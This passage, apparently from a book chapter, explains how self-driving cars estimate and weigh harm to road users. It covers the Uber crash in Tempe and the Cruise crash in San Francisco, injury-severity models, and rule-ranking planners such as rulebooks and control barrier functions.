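Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the starting belief in simulation. When the car began with no belief in a hidden pedestrian, 75% of runs ended in a collision. When it began with a probability of 0.8, 5.3% did. All five types of pedestrian in the simulation entered the road, so a high starting belief was always correct. It also made the car slower, with successful runs taking 8.7 seconds on average instead of 6.4. On a real street, most parked vans have nobody behind them, and a car that assumed otherwise would slow down unnecessarily. Chen and colleagues suggest setting the starting belief with a model that interprets the scene, so that the belief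 would be high for a bus stopped at a crossing, for example.

A reasonable starting belief can still become wrong as the software updates it. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the belief that a pedestrian was present fell to zero while the view was still blocked. The car sped up and hit the pedestrian, who came into view too late for it to react. The software's model assumed that a hidden pedestrian would walk into view, so it counted the fact that none had appeared as evidence that nobody was there. Chen and colleagues fixed this by returning each imagined pedestrian to their starting position for as long as that position remained hidden.

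### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had done. The system reported no sensor failures, and it detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its labels and predictions changed as follows:

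| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
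| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. It generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and could assume the same of a bicycle. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road.

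Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians no goal if they were away from a crosswalk. To predict that they would cross, it had only their measured speed and direction, which it could use only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Yet Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to deal with people crossing away from crosswalks.

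The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was travelling at about 45 mph and was 74 metres from the point of collision. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's own braking limits. The system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for another second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system was also not designed to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe. The car was still travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

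The NTSB identified the operator's distraction by her phone, not the software, as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. But it also concluded that Uber had failed to manage the risks of a system that could not correctly classify Herzberg or predict her path.

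After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran a later version of the software on the original sensor data. Uber reported that this version would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The version included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much difference keeping the past positions made.

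### Who the detectors miss

Some pedestrians are harder for software to detect than others. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on images of about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. A detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score and ignores any that score below a threshold set by the user. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22% of pedestrians on average, ranging from 6% for the best detector to 42% for the worst.

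The miss rate was 3 percentage points higher for people seen from the side than for those facing the camera, and about 6 points higher than for those facing away. People crossing in front of a car usually appear side-on. People whose legs were straight and together, which usually means they are standing still, had a miss rate 7 points higher than those who seemed to be walking. Hiding a joint in the lower body, such as a knee or ankle, raised the miss rate by 21 points on average, compared with 5 points for part of the head. A detector is therefore especially likely to miss someone standing behind a parked car with only their head and shoulders showing.

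Earlier studies that Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite found that detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. They also found that miss rates were slightly higher for women than for men, and that precision was 2.8% lower for people with darker skin in poor light.

These figures come from single images, so they overstate how often a car would fail to notice someone altogether. A car takes many images, and it may also have lidar and radar. But extra images help less than they would if errors were independent, because a child who is hard to detect in one image will probably be hard to detect in the next, for the same reasons. With independent errors, a 22% chance of missing a pedestrian in each image would mean only about a 0.05% chance of missing them in five images in a row.

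The miss rate also depends on the detection threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the miss rate of one general-purpose detector from 20% to 62%. A lower threshold misses fewer people but produces more false detections, and a car that brakes for each of these may cause a crash behind it. Setting the threshold therefore involves a tradeoff between the safety of people the detector might miss and the safety of people who could be hurt in such a crash.

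### What a label decides

The label the software gives a road user affects the predicted severity of their injuries in a collision, as well as their predicted path. Geisslinger's harm model, for example, uses different parameters for people in vehicles than for pedestrians and cyclists. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle, the planner will calculate their harm as if a vehicle's body protected them.

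Keeping the class probabilities reduces this problem. Suppose the software gives an object a 0.6 probability of being a vehicle and 0.4 of being a pedestrian, and that a collision would cause harm of 0.1 to someone in a vehicle and 0.8 to a pedestrian. A planner that uses only the most probable label estimates the harm at 0.1, while one that averages over both possibilities estimates it at 0.38, which is a much stronger reason to slow down.

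Class probabilities cannot help someone the software has not detected. Unless the planner allows for undetected people, it will calculate no risk to them, however fairly it shares risk among everyone else. Geisslinger's planner does not use age or gender, by design, but he acknowledges that it does not correct for worse detection of under-represented groups, which he leaves to the perception software. If that software misses more children than adults, the planner will give children less protection, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. Similarly, Uber's engineers decided that the software should assume an unknown object would stay where it was. For much of the time that Herzberg was crossing the road, this gave the car no reason to brake for her, although the engineers had not decided that her life mattered less than anyone else's.

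## Estimating the harm a manoeuvre would cause

Once the software has labelled the people nearby and predicted their paths, the planner must assign a number to the harm each possible collision would cause them, the *H* in *R = p × H*. Simulating each crash in detail would take too long, so most models rely on a few quantities that the car can estimate in advance, such as masses, speeds and the angle of impact.

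### Change of velocity

How badly a crash injures someone depends heavily on how much it changes their velocity, a quantity known as delta-v. If vehicles A and B collide and move off together, conservation of momentum gives

$$\Delta v_A=v_{\text{closing}}\,\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B},\qquad v_{\text{closing}}^2=v_A^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha+v_B^2$$

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between the two directions of travel. The closing speed is the sum of the two speeds in a head-on crash and the difference between them in a rear-end crash.

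In the simulation by de Moura and colleagues, the self-driving car has a mass of 2,185 kg and the oncoming car 1,145 kg, each including 80 kg for a person. Suppose they collide head-on at 10 metres per second each, a closing speed of 20 metres per second. The heavier car's velocity changes by 1,145/3,330 × 20 ≈ 6.9 metres per second, and the lighter car's by 2,185/3,330 × 20 ≈ 13.1. The people in the lighter car fare worse, although both cars were travelling at the same speed.

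The two velocity changes always add up to the closing speed, and the masses determine how it is divided. If the heavier car collided with a 20-tonne truck, the car's velocity would change by nine-tenths of the total. If the car instead hit a stationary 80 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's velocity would change by about 9.6 metres per second and the car's by less than 0.4.

### From delta-v to harm

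De Moura and colleagues define harm as delta-v multiplied by a constant for physical vulnerability:

$$h=c_{\text{vul}}\times\Delta v$$

They intend the constant to come from curves that relate speed to the risk of death. In their simulation, however, the speeds were too low for the curves to show a difference between pedestrians and car occupants, so they set it to 1 for everyone. With that setting, one manoeuvre has an expected harm of 6.94 for the oncoming car, and another has an expected harm of 4.38 for a pedestrian. The estimate is higher for the people in the car, even though only they have a vehicle body around them.

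Geisslinger and colleagues estimate a probability instead. The Abbreviated Injury Scale grades injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable), and a person's MAIS is the grade of their worst injury. MAIS3+ therefore means at least one injury that is serious or worse. The model gives the probability of this outcome as

$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

This is a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off near 1. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to a US government database of crash reports, once for people in vehicles and once for pedestrians and cyclists. The term *c*<sub>area</sub> depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. They gave it the same value for the left and right sides to reduce a bias in the data against front-seat passengers. Every moving car has a driver but many have no passenger, so a model fitted to the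 raw records could give a lower harm estimate for hitting the passenger's side.

The shape of the curve affects both the total harm and how it is split between the cars. With invented values of *c*₀ = 5, *c*₁ = 0.3 and *c*<sub>area</sub> = 0, the logistic curve gives a probability of serious injury in the head-on crash above of about 5% in the heavier car and 26% in the lighter one. The second harm is five times the first on this curve, but only about twice the first under De Moura and colleagues' formula. With equal constants, their formula also gives the same total harm however unequal the cars' masses are, because the two delta-vs always add up to the closing speed. On the logistic curve, the total harm in this crash would be lower if the cars had equal mass.

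A trajectory may bring the car close to a cyclist at several moments, each with its own collision probability *p* and harm *H*. Geisslinger and colleagues use the highest value of *p × H* along the planning horizon as the trajectory's risk for that cyclist, rather than the sum, because the risks at different moments are not independent.

### A barrier or two pedestrians

Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making and Path Planning*, compare two crashes whose harms have no common unit. A car with two people inside is 10 metres from a rigid barrier. It can brake and hit the barrier, or brake while steering into two pedestrians. If it starts at 20 metres per second, it hits either one at 17.3 metres per second.

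For the occupants, the model estimates how far the front of the car would crumple. It treats the car as a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, which Pickering and Burnham set using a detailed computer model of a 2010 Toyota Yaris. The greatest crumpling at impact speed *v* is

$$x_{\max}=v\sqrt{m/k}$$

For this car it is 0.69 metres. The crumple zone is only 0.59 metres long, so the barrier would push into the passenger compartment. For the pedestrians, the model uses impact speed alone. It then puts both crashes on one scale:

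| Crumpling of the car (metres) | Speed at which the car hits a pedestrian (metres per second) | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 6.7 | 1 |
| 0.42 | 11.2 | 4 |
| 0.58 | 15.6 | 36 |
| 0.73 | 20.1 | 576 |
| 0.89 | 24.6 | 14,400 |

The costs assigned to the levels are the squares of 1!, 2!, 3!, 4! and 5!. Between two levels, the cost is a weighted average of their costs. Pickering and Burnham chose this sequence to give severe collisions very high costs, and did not derive it from injury data.

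They attach two decision algorithms to the model. The "deontological" one, which they base on Kant, never changes course. The "utilitarian" one, which they base on Bentham, multiplies each cost by the number of people and steers onto the path with the lower total. They ran both with two occupants, three starting speeds and up to four pedestrians. The costs added up to 1,531 for the utilitarian algorithm and 2,150 for the deontological one. The utilitarian algorithm was bound to score lower because it minimises the number they used to compare the two. The deontological algorithm doesn't use the costs, so whom it hits depends on which lane the car was already in.

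The results also contain an arithmetical error. At 0.69 metres, the weights are 0.2946 on the third level and 0.7054 on the fourth, so the barrier should cost

$$2\times(0.2946\times36+0.7054\times576)\approx834$$

The published cost of hitting the barrier is 390, which is what the formula gives if the two weights are swapped. Hitting the two pedestrians has a cost of 476, so the car would choose the barrier under the published figures. With the corrected figures, it would hit the pedestrians instead, and would even hit three, at a cost of 715, to spare its two occupants.

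This result is hard to accept, and it comes from how the scale matches the two kinds of crash. A Yaris that hits a wall at 35 mph crumples by about 0.58 metres, which is the third level, and hitting a pedestrian at 35 mph is also the third level. The model therefore rates the occupant and the pedestrian as about equally badly hurt, but Pickering and Burnham's own sources suggest that the pedestrian would be hurt worse. They describe the third level as injurious but not fatal for occupants, yet they cite a British study of 108 collisions in which 11% of pedestrians struck at 50 to 60 km/h (31 to 37 mph) died and the other 89% were severely injured.

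### What the models leave out

Geisslinger and colleagues leave out property damage and personal traits on principle, because they think injury to people must clearly take priority and want to comply with ethics committees and the law in many countries. Other facts are missing for lack of data. De Moura and colleagues wanted injury curves that account for collision angle, vehicle masses and how well the vehicles' structures match, but most of the curves they found covered only deaths and frontal crashes.

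Age is a debatable input to a harm model. Pickering and Burnham name age, vehicle type and impact speed as three influences on a pedestrian's injuries, but they hold age fixed to simplify both the modelling and the ethics. The usual moral objection is to valuing people by age, for example by favouring a child who has more years left to live, which is different from using age to predict injury. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to be seriously injured by the same blow, so a planner that accounted for age would give the older person more room. A model without age would protect them only as much as an average adult. However, cameras would often misjudge age, and a manufacturer would struggle to convince the public that it used age only to predict injuries.

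The models leave out seat belt use mainly because the car cannot detect it in other vehicles. Even if it could, there would be a reason to ignore it, because a planner with this information would rate a crash as less harmful to belted drivers and might steer towards them because they had taken precautions. All three models include mass, although it has a similar effect, lowering the estimated harm to people in heavy cars.

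### One scale for every injury

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking death against an injury that limits someone for life. But a planner that uses the probability of MAIS3+ gives the same weight to both, and to a serious injury that heals completely. In the British figures, every pedestrian struck at 50 km/h or more had a severe or fatal injury, but the proportion who died was 11% at 50 to 60 km/h and 50% above 60 km/h. A measure of "severe or worse" gives both groups the same score. The sample is small, and the British category of severe injury is not identical to MAIS3+, but any measure with a single threshold has this problem.

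Fatality curves have the opposite fault, because they ignore survivors' injuries. De Moura and colleagues accept that the probability of serious injury would be more informative.

Pickering and Burnham's scale distinguishes between levels of severity, but its steps are so large that adding up the costs gives absurd results. Hitting 100 pedestrians at 11.2 metres per second (about 40 km/h) has a total cost of 400, while hitting one at 20.1 (about 72 km/h) has a cost of 576. By the British figures, the first collision would kill about four people and severely injure about 43, and the second would have about a 50% chance of killing the pedestrian.

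A single scale of harm is easiest to defend when every option endangers the same people in the same way. A lower delta-v is then better, whatever the shape of the curve relating delta-v to harm. When the options endanger different people or cause different kinds of injury, the curve's shape can affect who gets hurt. A probability of serious injury is still preferable to an invented harm score, because researchers can check it against crash records. A planner could also estimate the probabilities of death and serious injury separately and give each an explicit weight. Someone would still have to decide how much worse death is than serious injury, but other people could see and challenge that decision.

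### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Pickering and Burnham's simulation stops when the car first touches something. The formulas for delta-v also describe a single impact. Real collisions often continue after the first impact, and what the car does next can add to the injuries.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, then fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

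Cruise (2024) published an analysis of the crash it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. After a collision, the car's software estimated the severity from the likelihood of injury, using factors such as the type of object and the side of the car that was hit. It then selected how to stop. The woman was so close to the front bumper that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but a map error prevented the software from detecting this.

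The changing labels helped cause the failure in the Tempe crash, but here they didn't affect the car's response after the impact, because at that stage the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user. The software misjudged where she was and never tracked her legs, although one of the cameras showed them throughout. The car stopped only because her body resisted its motion and the wheels slipped, which the software registered as a fault in the vehicle.

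A harm model based on delta-v would also have underestimated the danger. The first impact changed the woman's velocity by about 8.3 metres per second, while the car dragged her at no more than 3.4. De Moura and colleagues' formula would rate the dragging as less than half as harmful as the first impact, and the dragging falls below the lowest level on Pickering and Burnham's scale. These models were not designed for a person trapped under a car, where the injuries come from the wheels and the road surface.

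Expected harm can still guide the decision to move, provided that the planner considers the possibility of someone being underneath. Suppose that dragging a person would add harm of 0.9, and that staying in the lane carries a 1% chance of a rear-end collision with harm of 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) Staying has a risk of 0.001, so the car should move only if the probability *q* that someone is trapped satisfies

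$$0.9\,q<0.001$$

So *q* must be below about 0.11%. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of them can hardly be that confident. Cruise's software acted on its conclusion that there had been a side impact, much like a planner that uses only the most probable label.

The car was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the safest option available. He argues that the car should have needed a remote operator's permission before moving again. The operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) similarly concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging. Cruise recalled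 the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the updated version would have kept the car stationary.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that it may not have been able to, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have either. But Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have been enough. The car braked about half a second later than that. Koopman adds that almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's own predictions of their paths were consistent with a collision. The software checked whether either path would cross the robotaxi's, but not whether the two might collide with each other, so it made no allowance for the crash that threw her into the robotaxi's lane.

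## Writing driving ethics as explicit rules

A planner that estimates harm needs masses, speeds and impact angles, and Cruise's software got even the side of the impact wrong. A rule such as "do not hit a pedestrian" needs less information, because the car only has to recognise the pedestrian and keep clear. Partly for this reason, *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) recommends basing a car's ethics on collisions instead of injuries. But rules conflict, and a computer can't follow them until somebody has defined what counts as breaking each one and which takes priority.

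### Constraints and costs

Gerdes and Thornton, two Stanford engineers, start from a controller that only has to follow a path smoothly. Its cost function is

$$J=C_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i^2+C_2\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}|\delta_{j+1}-\delta_j|$$

where *e* is the car's distance from the desired path at each step and *δ* is the steering angle. Raising *C*₂ gives gentler steering but lets the car stray further from the path.

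Gerdes and Thornton make collision avoidance a constraint, so that comfort can never justify a collision the car could have avoided. They advise against adding a term for hitting a pedestrian and giving it an enormous weight, because weights of very different sizes can make the calculation unstable and the steering erratic. An enormous weight also obscures the priority, because it treats a pedestrian's death as equal to some large number of jerks of the wheel.

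In a dilemma, however, no trajectory meets every constraint, and the problem has no solution. The usual remedy is a slack variable *s*, which lets the car break a constraint at a price:

$$\min\; J+W s\qquad\text{subject to}\quad g\le s,\quad s\ge 0$$

Here *g* measures how far the trajectory intrudes into the space reserved for another road user. If *W* is large enough, *s* stays at zero whenever the car can avoid intruding. When it cannot, the planner minimises the weighted intrusion. By giving different constraints different weights, Gerdes and Thornton enforce three rules modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding the collision would break the first rule. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding the collision would break either of the first two rules.

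Unlike Asimov's robots, a car with these rules has no duty to prevent harm that it did not cause, so it would not ram the skidding motorcyclist in Keeling's example to save the crowd. Gerdes and Thornton accept that the rules will sometimes produce a worse outcome, such as severe property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury.

The weights do not enforce the ranking perfectly. Suppose the penalty for each metre of intrusion is 100 for a pedestrian's space and 1 for a vehicle's. Intruding one centimetre into the pedestrian's space then adds a penalty of 1, while intruding two metres into the vehicle's space adds 2, so the car moves towards the pedestrian. This may be sensible if the reserved space includes a generous margin, but the car is comparing penalties rather than following a strict ranking. Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge that their method becomes consequentialist in a dilemma.

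One approach treats traffic laws as costs from the start, because human drivers do. People drive slightly over the speed limit and cross double yellow lines to get round double-parked vehicles. In a simulated example, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and remains there, adding to the obstruction. If crossing them only adds a cost, the car can pass on the left where overtaking is legal and nothing is coming, or use the shoulder where the other lane is too dangerous.

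Thornton, Pan, Erlien and Gerdes developed this combination of constraints and costs further in a 2017 paper. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), Thornton tested it on a real vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line. She used virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, to guide how she chose the weights. In their chapter, she and Gerdes suggest, for example, that an automated ambulance could leave pedestrians a wider margin than other vehicles do.

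In *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles*, Németh (2023) takes a stricter view. His controller never lets the car mount the pavement, even when it looks empty, because the sensors could be wrong. If the controller finds no collision-free trajectory, the car holds its course and brakes as hard as it can. Németh draws on Protestant ethics and argues that a car that broke rules binding on human drivers would show hubris. His practical reason is that other people can protect themselves better from a car whose movements they can predict. His braking rule resembles Davnall's advice to brake in a straight line, but Németh also applies it to collisions with vehicles.

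### How a rulebook compares two trajectories

A rulebook makes the priorities explicit instead of leaving them implicit in weights. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea at the self-driving company nuTonomy in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that gives a possible outcome a violation score, which is zero for full compliance and increases with the severity of the breach. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene.

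The way a rule scores violations affects how the car behaves when it breaks the rule. If a speed-limit rule gives 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has already broken the limit gains nothing by slowing down. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid someone will still slow down as much as possible. No outcome is infeasible in a rulebook, so the car always has a least bad option.

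The priorities form what mathematicians call a preorder. One rule may rank above another, two rules may have equal rank, or they may have no ranking between them at all. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y* if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y),\ \text{there is a higher rule } r' \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

In other words, *x* can be worse on a rule only if it is better on a more important one.

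Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching an obstacle. Avoiding a blockage is the most important rule, and keeping the path short is the least important. Lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle fall between them and are not ranked against each other.

| Rule | *a*: stay blocked | *b*: pass within the lane | *c*: cross the line | *d*: cross the line on a longer path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
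| Blockage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path length | Shortest | Second shortest | Third shortest | Longest |

Passing within the lane (*b*) ranks above staying blocked (*a*), because *b* is worse only on path length and better on blockage. But *b* and *c* are not comparable, because *b* is worse on one of the two middle rules, *c* is worse on the other, and they tie on the only rule above those.

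Censi and colleagues leave such gaps on purpose, so that regulators can fix the most important priorities and manufacturers can decide the rest. A manufacturer that ranks lane keeping above clearance makes *b* the better choice, while the reverse ranking favors *c*. The choice mattered little in their planning experiment because the obstacle was a stationary vehicle. If the obstacle were a cyclist, the same gap would let the manufacturer decide how closely the car passes a vulnerable road user.

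Two trajectories are also incomparable when each does better on a different one of two equally ranked rules, but developers may merge such rules into a single weighted score. Censi and colleagues do this for a car that must change lane near a junction. They add the penalty for changing lane late to a constant times the penalty for turning sharply, and the constant affects which path the car takes. A rulebook can therefore include weights, but only between rules of the same rank.

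### Ranking compared with a weighted sum

If every rule has its own place in a single ranking, the rules order trajectories lexicographically, like words in a dictionary. The second rule matters only when trajectories tie on the first, and the third only when they also tie on the second.

A weighted sum can reproduce a strict ranking of rules when each rule is either kept or broken, with no degrees of violation. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses weights that are powers of two. With four strictly ranked rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule is worse than breaking the other three together.

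A weighted sum can fail to reproduce a strict ranking of rules once violations are scored by degree. Suppose the top rule is scored by expected harm, the second by seconds spent over the lane line, and harm has a weight of 1,000. One trajectory has a harm of 0.010 and spends five seconds over the line, for a total of 15. Another has a harm of 0.011 and stays in its lane, for a total of 11. The sum favours the second trajectory, even though the ranking favours the first because its expected harm is lower. A weight of 10,000 would make them agree here, but they would disagree again if the difference in harm were only 0.0001, and no finite weight removes every such case.

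The ranking guarantees that the car never accepts more danger for the sake of comfort. But when the top score is continuous, options almost never tie exactly, so the lower rules rarely affect the choice. A car that ranked collision risk first would slow to a crawl for any reduction in risk, however small, which is the freezing robot problem again.

One solution is to use a threshold. Censi and colleagues' clearance rule gives a score of zero to every trajectory that leaves at least a set distance, so lower-ranked rules can decide between those trajectories. Setting the distance is an ethical choice, just as setting a weight is.

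Treating nearly equal scores as ties is less reliable. Suppose that differences in harm of up to 0.001 count as ties, and consider three trajectories:

| Trajectory | Harm | Seconds over the line |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.010 | 3 |
| *y* | 0.011 | 2 |
| *z* | 0.012 | 1 |

Trajectory *y* beats *x* because they tie on harm and *y* spends less time over the line. *z* beats *y* for the same reason. But *x* beats *z* because it causes less harm, and the difference is too large to ignore, so each trajectory loses to one of the others. Rounding harm scores to fixed steps before the comparison avoids this cycle, although two almost identical trajectories may then round to different scores.

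### Who caused the collision

Censi and colleagues also consider splitting the collision rule in two, with collisions that are the self-driving car's fault ranked above those that someone else causes. They tested the effect in a planner, using a scenario in which two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and move towards the car at 1 metre per second. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second and may brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needs almost 13 metres to stop and cannot avoid a collision.

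With a single collision rule, scored by the car's speed at impact, the planner swerves into the opposite lane because the longer path gives the car more distance to brake. With the split rule, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road. This collision happens at a higher speed but is not the car's fault.

Splitting the rule can make the same difference at the parked van. Suppose that the pedestrian has stepped out and the self-driving car is empty. Braking would do harm of 0.5 to the pedestrian, while swerving would do harm of 0.2 to each person in the oncoming car. (These numbers are invented.) Assume also that the car was driving carefully, so that hitting the pedestrian would not be its fault, whereas crossing a solid line into oncoming traffic would be. Four rankings give these results:

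| Ranking, most important rule first | Other lane clear | Oncoming driver alone | Oncoming family of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane; avoid collisions | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| Avoid collisions (scored by total harm); stay in lane | Swerve | Swerve | Brake |
| Avoid at-fault collisions; avoid other collisions; stay in lane | Swerve | Brake | Brake |
| Avoid pedestrians and cyclists; avoid vehicles; stay in lane | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |

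Three of the four rankings allow the swerve when the other lane is clear, which seems right. They disagree when someone is in it. Under Gerdes and Thornton's rules, shown in the bottom row, the car swerves no matter how many people are in the oncoming vehicle.

Ranking fault first has a worse problem, because a car that followed the ranking strictly would kill the pedestrian to avoid scratching the oncoming car's wing mirror. It would treat any collision that was its own fault as worse than any collision someone else caused. This ranking is better at protecting the manufacturer from liability than at keeping people safe. Designers could make it ignore at-fault collisions below a certain severity, but they would again have to choose a threshold.

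Fault is also hard to score from a trajectory that starts now, because it can depend on how the car was driven earlier. If the car approached the van too fast to stop for anyone stepping out, the collision with the pedestrian may be partly the car's fault, even if it now brakes perfectly.

### Testing whether an act is permitted

Some researchers use logic to decide whether an act is permitted, instead of ranking its outcome against others. A common test is the doctrine of double effect, which Foot discussed before proposing her own distinction between duties. In its usual form, the doctrine permits an act with a good and a bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent does not intend the bad effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

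A computer needs a causal model to apply the doctrine. Programmers can write one in an action language, a formal notation for stating what each action causes and under what conditions. Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia used this approach to model the doctrine and the trolley problem as a logic program. One way to check whether a harm is a means to a good effect is to delete the harm from the causal chain and see whether the good effect still follows.

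In the parked van case, swerving saves the pedestrian whether or not anyone is in the other lane. The harm to the oncoming driver is therefore a side effect, and the doctrine permits the swerve if that harm is small enough compared with the harm to the pedestrian. In Keeling's case, accelerating saves the crowd only because the car hits the motorcyclist, so the doctrine forbids it. This agrees with Keeling's judgement that the car may brake.

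Related work separates the ethical test from the rest of the system. Donaldson and co-authors, who were not writing about driving, express deontological principles in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Their principles imply "test propositions", which connect ethical reasoning with observation without deriving what ought to be done from facts alone. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, propose systems that complete a task as well as they can while following an ethical framework. For a Markov decision process, this means choosing the best policy from those that comply:

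$$\max_{\pi}\,V(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\ \text{complies with the ethical framework}$$

The reward function then doesn't have to put a price on ethics, and developers can change the framework without redefining the task.

Louise Dennis and colleagues use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a certain property. They can show that an agent always selects the most ethical plan available under its policy, given its beliefs, but not that those beliefs are true. Uber's software in Tempe treated Herzberg as a stationary object for much of the time she was crossing, and a verified agent with the same belief could have driven on without breaking any rule.

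Permissibility tests also don't always determine what the car should do, since several manoeuvres may pass, or none, and the car still has to act. The doctrine's last condition requires a comparison of harms, so designers still face the problems of estimating them. Intention is awkward to apply to a planner, too, because programmers have to decide which terms in its cost function count as its aims and which effects are merely foreseen.

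### From a ranking to a steering command

A rulebook compares finished trajectories but does not provide a way to find good ones. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) combine ranked rules with a realistic model of how a car moves. They require every pair of rules to be comparable, with one ranked above the other or both ranked equally.

The controller first tries to satisfy every rule. If that is impossible, it relaxes the lowest-priority rules first and includes the size of each breach in the cost function. Limits on the vehicle itself, such as maximum braking, are never relaxed. For example, if a pedestrian walks into the lane, the car may drop below the minimum speed limit or leave its lane to avoid a collision.

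To enforce a rule, the controller uses a control barrier function *b*, which is positive while the car complies. For a clearance rule, *b* could be the distance to a cyclist minus the required distance. In the simplest case, the controller must satisfy

$$\dot b+k\,b\ge 0$$

where *ḃ* is the rate at which *b* changes and *k* is a positive constant. If *k* is 1 per second and the car has 5 metres to spare, the gap may shrink by at most 5 metres per second. With 1 metre to spare, it may shrink by at most 1 metre per second. The car therefore slows its approach before it reaches the limit. Steering and braking affect the gap less directly than this equation suggests, so Xiao and colleagues use a more elaborate version for many rules.

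They also use the controller to judge trajectories after the fact. A trajectory fails if the controller can find another that breaks the ranked rules less. This is fairer than failing every trajectory that breaks a rule, because sometimes the car can't avoid breaking one. But a pass only means that this controller found no better trajectory.

### Testing the order against human judgement

Nobody can derive the correct order of rules from the mathematics. Censi and colleagues think only human safety's place at the top is beyond discussion. They think the other priorities affecting safety and liability should be set by regulation after public debate, not by engineers.

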